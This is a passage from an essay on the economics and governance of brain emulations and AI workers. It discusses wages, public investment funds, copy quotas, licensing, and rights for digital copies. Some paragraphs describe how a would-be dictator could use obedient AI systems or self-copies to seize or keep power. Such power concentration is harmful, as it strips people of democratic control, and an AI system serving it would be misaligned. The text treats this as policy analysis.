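Prices may also fall too late. If a trader's implant gives her a ten-year lead, she may own the firm by the time her colleagues can afford one. On the other hand, later buyers often get a better and safer product. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, because no implant has yet enhanced a healthy person.

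Cheap implants would increase the pressure on people who don't want one, because once nearly everyone has one, employers may design the work around it, much as many jobs now assume that everyone has a smartphone. Bostrom and Shulman also worry about pressure from political movements, religious authorities and families once technology can change people's motives. They are particularly concerned that factions might push members to prove their commitment by making themselves more loyal. Present implants can't make people more loyal, but a law against requiring such changes would be much easier to pass before any powerful group depended on them.

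Researchers could learn something about the effects of early access to enhancement by studying AI assistants instead of surgery. They could give the assistants to a random half of the staff in many offices, give them to the other half a year later, and see whether the second group caught up in pay and promotion. If the gap lasted, making enhancement cheaper over time might not remove the advantage of the people who got it first.

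### Ordinary AI could do most of this first

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes much the same argument about wages as Hanson, but for AI that can do human work rather than for emulated human brains. The world's supply of computing routinely doubles every few years, while doubling physical infrastructure such as the American railway network would be a huge task. The number of AI workers could therefore grow faster than the equipment they need, and each extra worker, human or AI, would add less to output and earn less.

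AI is also an easier route to power than emulation. A company doesn't have to scan anybody, and an AI model needs far fewer chips than a detailed emulation. A would-be dictator could train an AI system to obey without first finding a willing person to emulate. Bostrom and Shulman say that several groups in society should jointly control any autonomous AI police or army, to prevent coups. A law that covered only emulated soldiers would miss AI soldiers, which are the more likely threat.

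Emulations would have a much stronger claim to vote than chatbots, so mass copying would be a problem for honest democracies as well as corrupt ones. A ruler who trusted nobody else could also appoint copies of himself, and go on ruling after his body died. A copied person might have a conscience that the owner hadn't planned for, but it would be unwise to rely on this, because owners would try to select or edit it away.

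### Sharing the gains and limiting the owners

Hanson would let people copy themselves, tax the copies, and give the money to those who lose out. He admits that, counting each copy separately, this taxes the poor to pay the relatively rich. He also suggests letting people swap part of their future wages for shares in investment funds. That would work only if they did it early, because nobody will pay much for a lawyer's future wages once there are cheap emulated lawyers.

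Public ownership would reach people who have nothing to swap. Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years. A similar fund could own part of the data centres and the companies that run copies. The fund should receive income from them without controlling the machines, because a government that ran all the copies would be well placed to build Shulman's uniform police force.

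If emulations made the world vastly richer, providing for humans could take very little of its wealth. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes a split in which 99.99% of all resources go to digital minds that benefit from them far more than humans do, and 0.01% go to humans, who might still be richer than they are today. This arrangement would be hard to maintain because humans would depend on the goodwill of a much larger and faster-thinking population.

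Limits on copying would slow everything down. The same paper suggests requiring people to post a bond that covers the needs of anyone they create, or issuing permits under a quota. Running one cheap copy for ten years would cost about $2.6 million. A bond that size would prevent reckless copying but leave copying to the rich, so a quota with a limit per owner would be fairer.

Such limits would be hard to keep if other countries ignored them. Shulman expects emulations to make economies grow so fast that a country without rules could soon dominate the rest. Hanson adds that delay could increase inequality, because computers would be cheaper by the time the first emulations arrived, letting them multiply faster. That is a real drawback, but a delay would also give governments time to agree on the rules they currently lack.

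Licences would work well if copies stayed expensive. A government could require every site that could run one to register, report how many it was running and admit inspectors. With only a few hundred such sites in the world, cheating would be difficult. If a copy needed only 15 chips, thousands of companies could hide one, and inspectors would have to rely much more on reports from whistleblowers and from the copies themselves.

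Rights for copies would help there, because a copy that could complain, own property and move to another host would be less useful to a tyrant. Protection from editing and a right to leave should come first, since they limit the owner without giving anyone extra votes. A copy could start with a share of its original's vote and get a full vote after living apart for 18 years, much as a child gets one at 18. The quota would still have to apply, because otherwise a billionaire could gain votes by making copies 18 years in advance.
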